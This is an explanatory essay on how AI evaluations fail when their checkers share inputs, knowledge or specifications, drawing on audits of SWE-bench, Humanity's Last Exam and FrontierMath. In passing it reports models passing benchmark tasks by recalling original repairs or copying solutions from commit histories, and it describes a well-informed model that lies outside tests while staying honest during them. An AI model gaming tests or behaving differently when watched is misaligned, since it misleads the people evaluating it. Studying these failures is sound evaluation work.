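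Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for the one problem they had studied. Fifteen years later, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini concluded in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that separately developed versions improve reliability somewhat, but that their independence can't be assumed and the degree of dependence is hard to assess. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify the assumption for the most critical systems either. The question has become topical again because language models have made extra versions of a program easy to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes.

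### A shared input: the answers nobody had read

Checks can also fail together because they all depend on the same faulty material. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) describes frankly and in detail how this happened in the author's own work. The paper is a single-author preprint about one fault in one project.

Ballı wanted to measure the biases of LLM judges in Turkish and English. Each item paired a correct answer with an invented one, and the judge had to pick the correct one. The English items came from HaluEval, an existing benchmark. For the Turkish items, a DeepSeek model read a short encyclopedia passage and wrote both answers. DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM then acted as judges.

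GLM's accuracy was 96 per cent in English and 64 per cent in Turkish, a gap of 32 percentage points. Ballı tested this striking result in several ways:

- **Replication with more data.** The problem had first appeared with 50 Turkish items, on which GLM scored 54 per cent. With 500 items it scored 64 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 60 to 68.
- **A causal explanation.** GLM split Turkish text into fewer fragments than the other judges did, which seemed to rule out a problem with how it reads words. Technical reports on the GLM models suggested that they had seen relatively little training text outside Chinese and English. DeepSeek's Turkish answers were also very short, at about two words compared with about 45 for Gemini's. Ballı fitted this into the theory by reasoning that short answers give a judge little to go on, so the judge with the weakest Turkish would suffer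 most.
- **A controlled experiment.** Ballı had Gemini write the Turkish answers instead and kept the judges and the task the same. GLM scored 100 per cent on Gemini's items, compared with 61 per cent on a set of 200 of DeepSeek's. Ballı concluded that GLM had trouble with DeepSeek's output in particular, and made this the paper's central finding.

Then Ballı read 20 of the items. The code applied the same limit of five tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) to every DeepSeek response. That was plenty for a judge replying "A" or "B", but it cut off an invented answer just after an opening such as "Of course". In the full classification, none of the items was usable. Of the invented answers, 81.0 per cent were truncated openings of this type, 6.8 per cent were other fragments, and 12.2 per cent repeated the correct answer word for word, so the judge had two identical options. Gemini's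 answers had gone through separate code without this limit.

Ballı raised the token limit for writing answers to 300 and told the model to leave out conversational openings. After these changes, 98.8 per cent of the invented answers were valid, GLM scored 100 per cent on a set of 80 items, and the gap disappeared.

This was an implementation error. The specification required a plausible wrong answer, and the code didn't produce one. The extra items came from the same broken generator as the first 50, so they could only measure its effect more precisely. The causal explanation was also built to fit results from the broken items.

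The controlled experiment was more informative than Ballı acknowledges. GLM's perfect score on Gemini's Turkish items had already disproved the idea that it struggled with Turkish. But changing the writer also removed the length limit, and Ballı was misled because the experiment couldn't show which of the two mattered. The two-word average, which Ballı had before reading any items, was also a strong clue. It looked less odd than it was because Ballı had a theory that could explain it.

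A panel of judges would have hidden the fault, because a majority vote of the three models picked the correct answer on 96.2 per cent of the broken items, which looks like a score from a working test.

The fault also distorted a real effect. Ballı measured whether judges prefer an answer with a bullet point in front of it to the same answer in plain text. DeepSeek chose the bulleted version 43 per cent of the time when the Turkish answers were one or two words long, and 81 per cent of the time when they were 16 words or longer. A researcher with only the truncated answers would have wrongly concluded that DeepSeek preferred plain text.

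Ballı also ran a positive control to see whether a different design would have exposed this sort of fault. A program was supposed to make 50 Turkish sentences false by changing the first number in each, but Ballı deliberately made it skip this step at random, which left 20 sentences unchanged. Comparing each "false" sentence with its original correctly classified all 50 as changed or unchanged, without any human reading or calls to a model. A program can make this check when a fixed rule turns a right answer into a wrong one, but not when a language model makes up the wrong answer, because then there is no such rule to check.

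That contrast is useful but slightly oversimplified. The planted fault produced exact copies, which are about the easiest fault to detect. The same comparison would have flagged the exact copies that made up 12.2 per cent of the original Turkish set, and a minimum length would have flagged most of the rest. Simple automatic checks were therefore available for the original design too, but someone had to think of them first.

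Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each source before calculating any statistics. If a share p of the items is faulty, the chance of seeing at least one faulty item among n is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When 30 per cent of the items are faulty, reading 13 gives a 99 per cent chance of seeing one; when 10 per cent are faulty, it takes 44. In Ballı's case every item was faulty, so reading one would have been enough. According to the paper, nobody has yet read the English items this way.

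### Shared knowledge: a rule that four models missed

Checkers who look at sound material can still miss the same error if none of them knows or thinks of the relevant fact. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, tested this with language models that review computer code. Each of his three experiments used five short functions with one planted bug per function. A model reviewed every function five times without being told what the function was supposed to do. For comparison, Zietsman wrote tests aimed at each bug, and the tests caught every bug.

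The first experiment went against his hypothesis. The bugs were textbook mistakes, such as a leap-year function that left out the century rule, and Claude found every one in every run. A model evidently doesn't miss every error in code written by a model from its own family.

The second experiment used bugs that break a convention in a specialist field. Zietsman discarded the first run because comments in the code stated the conventions, which gave the reviewer, Claude, a specification to check against. With neutral comments, Claude found three of the bugs every time and a fourth in four of five runs. It never found the fifth, which was in a function that estimated interest rates between two known points by a method that bond markets don't use. In all five runs, Claude raised a concern about whether the data were sorted and declared the function correct.

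For the third experiment Zietsman used four reviewing models and five new bugs:

| What the function handled | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Start of the trading day for natural gas | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 2/5 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Ship identification numbers | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
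| Electricity bills | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |

All four models missed the medical bug in all 20 reviews. In ICD-10-CM, the American system of diagnosis codes, codes V00 to Y99 record the external cause of a condition. The rules do not allow any of these codes as the main diagnosis, but the function did. The rest of the function was reasonable, so a reviewer who didn't have the rule in mind had no reason to suspect an error.

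In the table, all five reviews gave the same verdict for 19 of the 20 combinations of model and function, so rerunning a model added almost nothing. Claude and Codex come from different companies but missed exactly the same two bugs. Adding Gemini to either of them would have caught the fuel bug, in which the function swapped the reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Claude confidently defended the swapped figures as the official rule.

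Zietsman calls these results directional and not statistically significant. He designed the bugs to test his hypothesis and knew where they were when he wrote the tests, which gave the tests an unfair advantage. Amazon Q runs on a Claude model, so the four reviewers came from only three model families. Claude also proposed the experimental design. Small hints in the code affected the results, as when Amazon Q's score on the gas function dropped from 5/5 to 2/5 after Zietsman removed an unused line. We can't estimate from five hand-picked bugs how often reviewers miss the same errors, and newer models may well know the medical rule.

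Zietsman concludes that the medical rule was absent from the training data of all four models. His evidence doesn't establish this, because the rule is in published guidelines and he never asked the models about it directly. The models may have been trained on the rule and failed to apply it, which would have the same result for someone who relies on their reviews.

### Verifiers that fail on different problems

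Other evidence is more encouraging about using several checkers that work in different ways. *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) compared three methods for deciding which of a model's answers to trust. The paper's own system, also called Theoria, rewrites a solution as a series of small steps, each with a stated justification, and has language models check every step. The other two methods asked a model, either Claude Opus or Codex, how confident it was in the whole solution.

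The answering model got 30 of the 185 expert-level test questions wrong, according to the answer key. Each method approved 105 answers. Theoria and Opus each approved 8 of the wrong answers, and Codex approved 7. At least one method approved 15 of the wrong answers, but only 2 were approved by all three.

Saldivar and Slivinski point out that identical methods would have shared all their errors. If the methods had instead been independent, each letting through its 7 or 8 wrong answers at random from the 30, Theoria and Opus would have shared about 2, as they did. Codex shared 4 with each of the others, compared with about 1.9 expected by chance. All three would have shared about 0.5 on average by chance, but they shared 2. So Theoria and Opus look roughly independent of each other and the other pairs are somewhat correlated, although the numbers are too small to say much more.

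Of the 67 answers that all three methods approved, 65 (97 per cent) matched the key, compared with 91 to 93 per cent when each method was used alone. However, requiring all three to agree meant that far fewer answers were approved.

The two remaining errors may not be errors. When Saldivar and Slivinski asked a panel of four language models to decide between Theoria's answers and the key, the overall verdict on both questions was "ambiguous". If three quite different methods accept an answer that the key rejects, it is reasonable to suspect the key. Using different checkers can therefore also help find mistakes in the key, but only if someone is willing to question it.

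In a further experiment, Saldivar and Slivinski planted one error in each of 95 proofs and had GPT-5.5 check them, either step by step or as a whole. Checking step by step caught 29 of 32 hidden assumptions, while checking the whole proof caught 20. Both methods caught 19 of 20 arithmetic mistakes. Writing out every step makes hidden assumptions easier to see, but arithmetic mistakes are visible without it.

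Four planted errors got past both methods. If the misses had been independent, we would expect fewer than one. The same model did the checking in both methods, so some overlap is not surprising.

Eckhardt and Lee's formula has a natural extension for checks of different types. Give each type its own miss probability, θ_A and θ_B:

joint miss rate = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive when both types of check tend to miss the same errors, and negative when each tends to catch the errors the other misses. In the earlier example, two checks of the same type both missed 13 per cent of errors. Suppose instead that 20 per cent of errors are hard for A but easy for B, another 20 per cent are hard for B but easy for A, and the remaining 60 per cent are easy for both. Each check still misses 20 per cent of errors on its own, but only 1.75 per cent get past both, compared with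 4 per cent if the checks were independent. This is a good reason to combine different types of check, such as a program that recalculates every number and a person who reads for sense.

### A shared specification

The benefit disappears when the error is in the specification given to all the checkers. A nurse, a language model and a program that searches for the word "doctor" may work in completely different ways, but all of them will pass the chest-pain answer if they apply the insurer's two-question form correctly, because "pass" is the correct result under that form.

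For an error like this, θ is close to 1 for every type of check. Checkers who apply the form more accurately miss the error more often. If four checkers each apply the form correctly 98 per cent of the time and make mistakes independently, all four will pass the chest-pain answer 92 per cent of the time. If training raises their accuracy to 99.9 per cent, that figure rises to 99.6 per cent.

The specification helps checkers find errors of execution. A wrong dosage in the fact list, a truncated answer and a bad proof step conflict with something the checkers can consult or work out, and each type of check gives another chance to notice the conflict. A specification error doesn't conflict with anything they have been told to look at. If such errors make up 10 per cent of the total, the pair of complementary checks that together missed 1.75 per cent will miss about 11.6 per cent, and most of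 those will be specification errors.

Formal proof has the same limit. Saldivar and Slivinski note that a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof) can flawlessly prove the wrong theorem if somebody mistranslates the problem. Similarly, if their own system, Theoria, reads "at most" as "at least" at the start, every later step can be justified and the answer will still be wrong. Theoria compares its starting point with the text of the problem, which catches some misreadings, but subtle ones can survive.

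Knight and Leveson's experiment couldn't have revealed a specification error either. They judged the 27 programs against a 28th, which was built for the same task from essentially the same requirements. If those requirements had specified the wrong moment to launch, all 28 programs could have agreed perfectly.

Some early researchers therefore tried to duplicate the specification as well as the program. Knight and Leveson describe a project in which Ramamoorthy and colleagues used two independently written specifications, compared them mathematically, and fixed the faults this exposed before anyone wrote the programs. Kelly and Avizienis used specifications in three different languages, but the same person wrote all three. Knight and Leveson describe the independence of those specifications as "syntactic only".

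The insurer could have done something similar with little effort. If the engineer and an emergency doctor had each written down what makes an answer safe, without seeing the other's version, the doctor would very probably have mentioned urgency, and comparing the two versions would have shown that the engineer had left it out. Two engineers might well have written matching rules that both left out urgency.

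## What did audits of expert-checked benchmarks find?

The insurer's evaluation is invented. Several of the benchmarks that AI companies rely on most had better reviewers, but later audits still found faults in about a sixth of the tasks or more, and in one benchmark in more than two-fifths.

### How one repair came to define a correct repair

SWE-bench (2023) tests whether a model can repair faults in real software. Its designers collected resolved fault reports, called "issues", from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the repair, and must write a change to the code, called a patch.

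To grade patches automatically, SWE-bench's designers reused the tests that came with each project's repair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that some of these tests fail on the old code and pass after the original repair. Others pass both before and after it, so they can show whether a patch has broken the rest of the program. A patch has to pass all of these tests, which the model never sees.

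The project's developers wrote their tests to confirm that one particular change worked, and had no reason to write tests that every correct repair would pass. In one task, a user of the scikit-learn library reports that a function ignores a setting called "copy". A programmer could reasonably respond by making the setting work. But the library's developers had agreed, in a discussion the model can't see, to warn users that the setting did nothing and would soon be removed. The test checks for the exact wording of that warning, so a model that made the setting work would fail.

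In Barr and colleagues' terms, this oracle is incomplete because it rejects correct work. Most people who quote a SWE-bench score take the specification to be "the patch resolves the issue", and under that specification the scikit-learn test is an implementation error. But faults like this one come from the designers' general rule, which judges a patch by whether it passes the tests from the original repair. That rule is a specification error, since a repair can be correct without resembling the original.

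OpenAI noticed the problem in 2024. It wanted to use SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, but impossible tasks made models look less capable than they were. It had 93 developers screen 1,699 of the tasks. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers then separately rated each task on whether the description was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid patches, and OpenAI kept the harshest rating.

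The developers flagged 38.3 per cent of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1 per cent for unfair tests. OpenAI threw out 68.3 per cent in all and chose 500 of the rest to form SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o scored 33.2 per cent on the new set with the best available setup, compared with 16 per cent on the old one.

OpenAI screened the tasks carefully and deliberately chose a rule that would remove too many rather than too few. The developers who reviewed them weren't necessarily experts in the projects, although they had time to study the code. They rated whether tests would reject good patches, but the form had no scale for tests that accept bad ones. Developers could only mention that problem in a box for other comments.

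### OpenAI's audit of February 2026

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of tasks were flawed. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve, and judged 14 invalid. They were also confident because the projects' maintainers (the people who decide which changes go in) had already accepted every original repair, and three annotators had already vetted every task.

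Both checks support the estimate less than they seem to. The maintainers had approved the repair, but that did not mean approving its tests as a standard for other repairs. The annotators had asked the right question, but citing their work as evidence of a low error rate assumes that they caught most of the errors.

Eight months later OpenAI published a larger audit, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark were responsible. It picked out the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and a further team rechecked every issue that they raised. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent:

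| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on details of the original repair | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

A task from the code-checking tool pylint has the first fault. Its tests import "get_annotation", a function the original developer wrote as part of the fix. The task description never mentions that name, so a patch that solves the problem with a function of another name crashes the tests. A task from the mathematics library SymPy has the second fault. Its tests cover all three issues that the original change fixed, but the description given to the model covers only one.

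The 59.4 per cent applies to 138 tasks that OpenAI chose because a strong model often failed them. This means 82 tasks were faulty, or 16.4 per cent of all 500. That is a minimum, because it assumes that the other 362 tasks have no faults, but it is still well above Brand and Denain's upper estimate of 10 per cent, or 50 tasks.

Some of those 362 probably have faults, because a model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the original repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI also probed models from three companies, including its own, and each reproduced original repairs or task descriptions from memory.

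Flaws in a sixth of the tasks matter most near the top of the scale. If nobody could solve the 82 flawed tasks without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer who lacked it would score 83.6 per cent. The best model scored 80.9 per cent. At that level, a gain of a point or two may well come from better recall of the original repairs. OpenAI concluded that improvements in the score no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real-world ability, and it stopped reporting the scores.

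The 2024 screening appears to have caught most of the flawed tasks. The developers kept around 539 of the 1,699 tasks and removed the other 1,160. If 16.4 per cent of the tasks they kept were flawed, they missed about 88. Even if only half of the removed tasks were flawed, they caught 580 out of 668 flawed tasks, or 87 per cent. Many flawed tasks still remained because the original set contained so many.

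One way to catch the remaining faults would have been to have programmers write patches from the description alone, then run the tests on those patches. A reviewer who only reads a test has to imagine all the correct patches it might reject, which is much harder when the original patch is shown beside it.

### The replacement had the same fault

OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, also moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro, and its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the benchmark as giving a clearer signal of advanced coding ability.

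OpenAI supported its recommendation with evidence about memorisation. Its probes had found fewer and milder cases of models reproducing SWE-bench Pro's solutions. It offered no matching audit of the tests, even though these also came from the history of real projects. A post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, appeared the next day. In the discussion, someone who had audited the whole set reported that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. This person had told the benchmark's developers and got no reply.

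OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious, based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then had AI agents investigate each flagged task in its original software environment, with a researcher making the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4 per cent of the 731). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. The other 445 tasks were not reviewed this closely, so the estimate leaves out any broken tasks the filter missed.

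OpenAI conducted this audit itself and has an interest in the outcome, because its models look better when a low score can be blamed on the benchmark. But OpenAI had to retract its own advice because of the audit, which also counted overly lenient tests, and those inflate models' scores. The engineers considered lenient tests the main problem in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 per cent in the agents' review. Excluding those tasks, the share of tasks with other faults was 24.7 per cent in the engineers' review and 23.3 per cent in the agents'. The outsider's range of 15 to 24 per cent, which covered only unsolvable tasks, is close to these figures.

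If about 24 per cent of the tasks really did reject correct work, a model with no inside knowledge could score at most about 76 per cent, but the best score was 80.3 per cent, up from 23.3 per cent eight months earlier. The top model must therefore have passed some of the faulty tasks, either by a lucky guess about the hidden requirements or by less legitimate means. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (the records of past changes).

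As with SWE-bench Verified, the faults in individual tests are implementation errors that come from a specification error, but this time the designers could have learned from the earlier benchmark. Reviewing 15 to 20 random tasks first, as Ballı recommends, would very probably have revealed the problem. OpenAI had engineers trained to recognise these faults in February, and such a small review would have taken them little effort.

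### Patches that pass but that maintainers would reject

The audits so far mostly found correct work that the tests reject. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) looked for bad work that the tests accept. (A "PR", or pull request, is a proposed change, and merging it into "main" adds it to the official code.) Four maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches as they would in real life. Of these patches, 265 had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. They came from five models and covered 95 tasks.

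The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs without being told which patches were written by humans. They approved only about 68 per cent of these, even though the projects had accepted all of them. METR therefore treated 68 per cent as the maximum and rescaled the models' results, so that an approval rate of 34 per cent would count as 50. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

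The 68 per cent figure shows that expert approval is an imperfect oracle too. Maintainers' standards vary and change over time, and these reviewers were looking at old issues without their usual automated checks. Most of their objections to the human repairs were probably minor, since on average they rated those repairs 90 per cent of the way to acceptable.

METR sorted the rejections by reason, and the reasons differ in what they imply about the benchmark. Some patches passed even though they didn't fix the issue or broke other code, so the tests contained implementation errors. Brand and Denain note one cause, which is that the benchmark runs only the tests in the files that the original repair changed. Other researchers have found patches that cause failures elsewhere when the project's full set of tests runs. Running that full set would be an obvious check.

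Other patches worked, but the maintainers objected to verbose code or to a style that ignored the project's conventions. The tests were never meant to assess style, so this isn't an error if users only want to know whether a model can fix faults. But if they want to know how much work a model would save a project, the specification omits something that matters, and better tests of behaviour won't supply it. Asking a few maintainers why they reject patches would have revealed the omission before anyone ran a model.

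METR cautions that the study doesn't show that models are incapable of writing acceptable patches, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which several generations of models have since overtaken. METR found weak evidence that maintainers' approval was rising more slowly than test scores, but the difference was small and uncertain among models that led the field when they were released.

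One METR result seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task (3.7 per cent) where the tests had rejected a valid patch. With so few tasks, the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 to 18 per cent. METR also counted only valid patches that models had written and the tests had rejected, so its count would miss an unfair test if no model had written a valid patch for that test to reject. OpenAI's engineers instead asked whether the tests *could* reject a valid patch, and they examined only tasks that o3 often failed.

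It is hard to fix both kinds of fault at once, because adding tests to catch more bad patches tends to make the tests depend on more details of the original repair. Brand and Denain point out that a task is close to impossible if only the original repair can pass its tests.

### Why hard benchmarks collect wrong answers

A short-answer benchmark avoids some of these difficulties, because an expert can write down the right answer and a program can compare it with the model's. But the way designers choose difficult questions can leave many wrong answers in the answer key.

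Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 5 per cent of them with wrong answer keys, and current models correctly answer 80 per cent of the rest. To make the benchmark hard, the designers keep only the questions that the models fail. On questions with wrong keys, the models are marked as failing even when they answer correctly, because their answers don't match the key.

Of the 950 sound questions, the designers keep the 190 that the models fail. They also keep all 50 questions with wrong keys, so 50 of the benchmark's 240 questions (21 per cent) have wrong keys. The share rose because the filter removed four-fifths of the sound questions and none of those with wrong keys, not because anyone became careless.

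This is an application of Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once we have seen its effect. If *w* is the share of submitted questions with wrong keys and *a* is the share of sound questions that the models answer correctly, then:

P(wrong key | models fail) = *w* / (*w* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *a*))

With *w* fixed at 5 per cent, the result depends heavily on how good the models are:

| Sound questions that the models answer correctly | Share of kept questions with wrong keys |
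|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 51% |

As models improve, designers who use this filter need more accurate experts. If the models get 80 per cent of sound questions right, keeping wrong answer keys to 5 per cent of the final benchmark requires experts who are wrong only about 1 per cent of the time.

The example simplifies a little. Models sometimes make the same mistake as the question's writer, and the filter then removes the bad question because their answers match the wrong key. Reviewers can also find wrong keys after the filter. If they caught half of the 50 and removed those questions, the final share would be about 12 per cent.

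### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced a benchmark of 2,500 questions that experts wrote in dozens of subjects. Ríos (2025) explains in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* that the benchmark's designers wanted questions that frontier models would fail, and selected questions that the models got wrong. Reviewers had little chance to undo the effect of this selection. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy.

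FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent experts to audit the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in 2025. About 30 per cent of the official answers conflicted directly with peer-reviewed research, about 50 per cent had support, and about 20 per cent depended on interpretation.

One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key gave oganesson, of which scientists have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid, that some chemists doubt it behaves like a noble gas, and that published tables of terrestrial gases leave it out. It also called the question trivia rather than research. The first three objections concern an implementation error in the key. The last concerns the specification, because even a perfect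 key wouldn't make trivia a good measure of research-level knowledge.

A revised version of the exam's paper reports a new peer review of a biology, chemistry and health subset. Experts disagreed with about 18 per cent of the answers, a rate the paper describes as normal for a benchmark at this level. When a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question, the figure rose to 25 per cent, fairly close to FutureHouse's. Much of the dispute was therefore about how many experts have to object before a question counts as wrong.

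The most thorough revision, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers the whole exam. Outside experts assessed every question, answer and explanation, and several models attempted each question eight times. The team's own experts then made the final decisions. The team accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and classed 689 as uncertain.

The 1,143 includes questions where only the explanation needed work, which doesn't affect a model's score, so it isn't a count of wrong keys. The published scores allow a better estimate. After the revision, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 9.95 percentage points on the text-only questions, and by 38.04 points on those whose question or answer had changed. If its accuracy on the rest stayed the same, the changed questions made up 9.95 / 38.04, or 26 per cent, of the text-only questions. The same calculation gives between 24 and 29 per cent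 for the other six models with published results.

The scores also fit the selection effect. The models got between 8 and 20 per cent of the faulty questions right before the revision, and 43 to 52 per cent afterwards. All seven did better on the corrected questions than on the revised exam as a whole. A wrong key can cause a model's correct answer to be marked wrong even on an easy question, so we would expect many of these questions to be fairly easy once corrected.

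Part of the gain could come from mistakes that several models share. Zhai and colleagues used models' answers as evidence when deciding which answer keys to doubt, and models also proposed some of the repairs. If the experts accepted a shared mistake, the new key would be wrong and the scores would still rise. The team works at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and one of these was among the seven compared. However, Qwen gained no more than its competitors, and the ranking barely changed.

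Some corrections are also debatable. One question concerned speculative decoding, in which one model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often the second model accepts the draft when both are the same model. The original answer was less than always, because hardware introduces small rounding differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, reasoning that the question was about the algorithm. An engineer who has seen drafts rejected on real hardware might prefer the original answer. The fault is arguably in the question, which didn't make clear whether it was about theory or practice.

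Wrong answer keys are implementation errors, and the right check for them is to have a second expert answer each question without seeing the key. A reviewer can't do that in a few minutes for questions at the edge of human knowledge. Keeping only the questions that models fail is a design fault. The designers wanted questions beyond the models' knowledge, but this rule selects questions on which the models and the key disagree, for whatever reason. The designers could have predicted the problem by working through the Bayes calculation at the design stage, and set aside more time to check the remaining questions.

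### FrontierMath

The errors in FrontierMath are more surprising, because mathematics has definite answers and the benchmark's reviewers had a more demanding job. Mathematicians wrote several hundred original problems for Epoch AI, with funding from OpenAI, which has exclusive access to some of the problems. Other mathematicians checked each problem for correctness and ambiguity. When Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed a second time, the reviewers found errors in about 1 problem in 20.

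In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then went through them. The corrected version came out on 12 June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the changes. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the original 350.

Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between 5 and 42 per cent. If 42 per cent of the problems had errors, a random sample of 20 would contain at most one error only about once in 3,500 tries. Either the two reviews counted different things as errors, or the review that found 5 per cent caught about one error in eight.

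People may have read the problems without solving them. A reader who follows a plausible solution can easily miss a small mistake, while someone who works the problem out alone will get a different answer and look for the reason. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that one of the public sample problems contained a formula that made no sense as written. Apparently nobody had reported it until one reader did, although the samples were meant to show how hard the benchmark was. The problem's author confirmed the mistake but thought that calling the whole problem nonsense went too far.

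These are implementation errors too, since everybody agreed that the key should contain the correct answer to the stated problem. The right check would have been to solve every problem afresh, but a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. AI models have since made that check much easier, but they were too poor at these problems to help much when Epoch built the benchmark.

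*The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that all models scored higher on the corrected version and that their rankings stayed similar. As with Humanity's Last Exam, the errors mattered little to anyone who only ranked models, but they led anyone who used the scores to judge how far AI was from expert mathematics to underestimate the models. Epoch could settle nearly all of its cases and discarded only 12 problems, whereas Zhai and colleagues had to leave more than a quarter of Humanity's Last Exam unresolved because they often couldn't establish whether an answer was right, particularly in engineering and the humanities.

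### Using failures to find wrong keys

The selection effect that spoils a benchmark can also help an auditor, because the questions that models fail are the best ones to check first if wrong keys collect there. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, used this method on 73 multiple-choice questions from existing exams. The researchers checked every question that at most one model had answered correctly against the original exam paper, and found two wrong keys, both in the same high-school exam. One of these keys listed two sampling methods in the wrong order. The other questions with very low scores were difficult, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the models couldn't see.

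OpenAI used the same logic to choose its 138 tasks, as did Brand and Denain when they chose tasks that no system had solved. Models' confidence can narrow the search further. Zhai and colleagues found that models were often confident in answers that a faulty answer key marked wrong, and the gap between GPT-5.2's confidence and its accuracy fell by more than half on the revised questions.

An auditor who reviews only the models' failures can't find answer keys that match the models' mistakes, or tests so weak that bad work passes. Corrections from such a review therefore tend to raise scores, as they did for SWE-bench, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath. METR reviewed mainly patches that had passed, and its correction lowered the scores. To get an unbiased estimate, an auditor has to randomly sample both passes and failures, even though most of the passes will turn out to be fine.

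## How does the error appear in evaluations of safety and alignment?

In most of these audits, somebody could compare the oracle with something outside it. METR could ask maintainers whether they would accept a patch, and a mathematician could solve a FrontierMath problem again. Evaluators of AI safety often can't do this. They may want to know whether a model is *aligned*, meaning it pursues the goals its developers intended, and whether it would do harm if a company gave it real power and little supervision. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can safely put a model in a position to cause serious harm and wait to see what it does.

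Evaluators therefore rely on proxies, such as honesty tests, invented scenarios and measurements of a model's internal workings. Obermeyer and colleagues could expose the gap between health costs and health needs because the hospital had blood test records. No comparable records exist for harm that a model hasn't yet had the chance to do, so evaluators usually can't quantify the specification error.

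### Honesty mistaken for accuracy

Someone who says that Sydney is the capital of Australia is honest but wrong if they believe it, and lying if they know that the capital is Canberra. A test that compares answers with the truth marks them down in both cases, and it gives full marks to a well-informed liar who has no reason to lie during the test.

TruthfulQA (2022) is a test of this type. Its 817 questions are written to elicit common misconceptions, and a model that has learned more facts will tend to do better. But developers treated such scores as evidence of honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic's honesty evaluations in 2023 tested whether models were "providing accurate and factual information".

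Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, had already measured how closely scores on TruthfulQA and other safety benchmarks follow general ability. They applied principal component analysis to the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation in scores, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score. They then correlated the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation ranges from −100 per cent, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 100 per cent, when the two are identical.

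| Benchmark | What it is supposed to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Grasp of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 78.7% |
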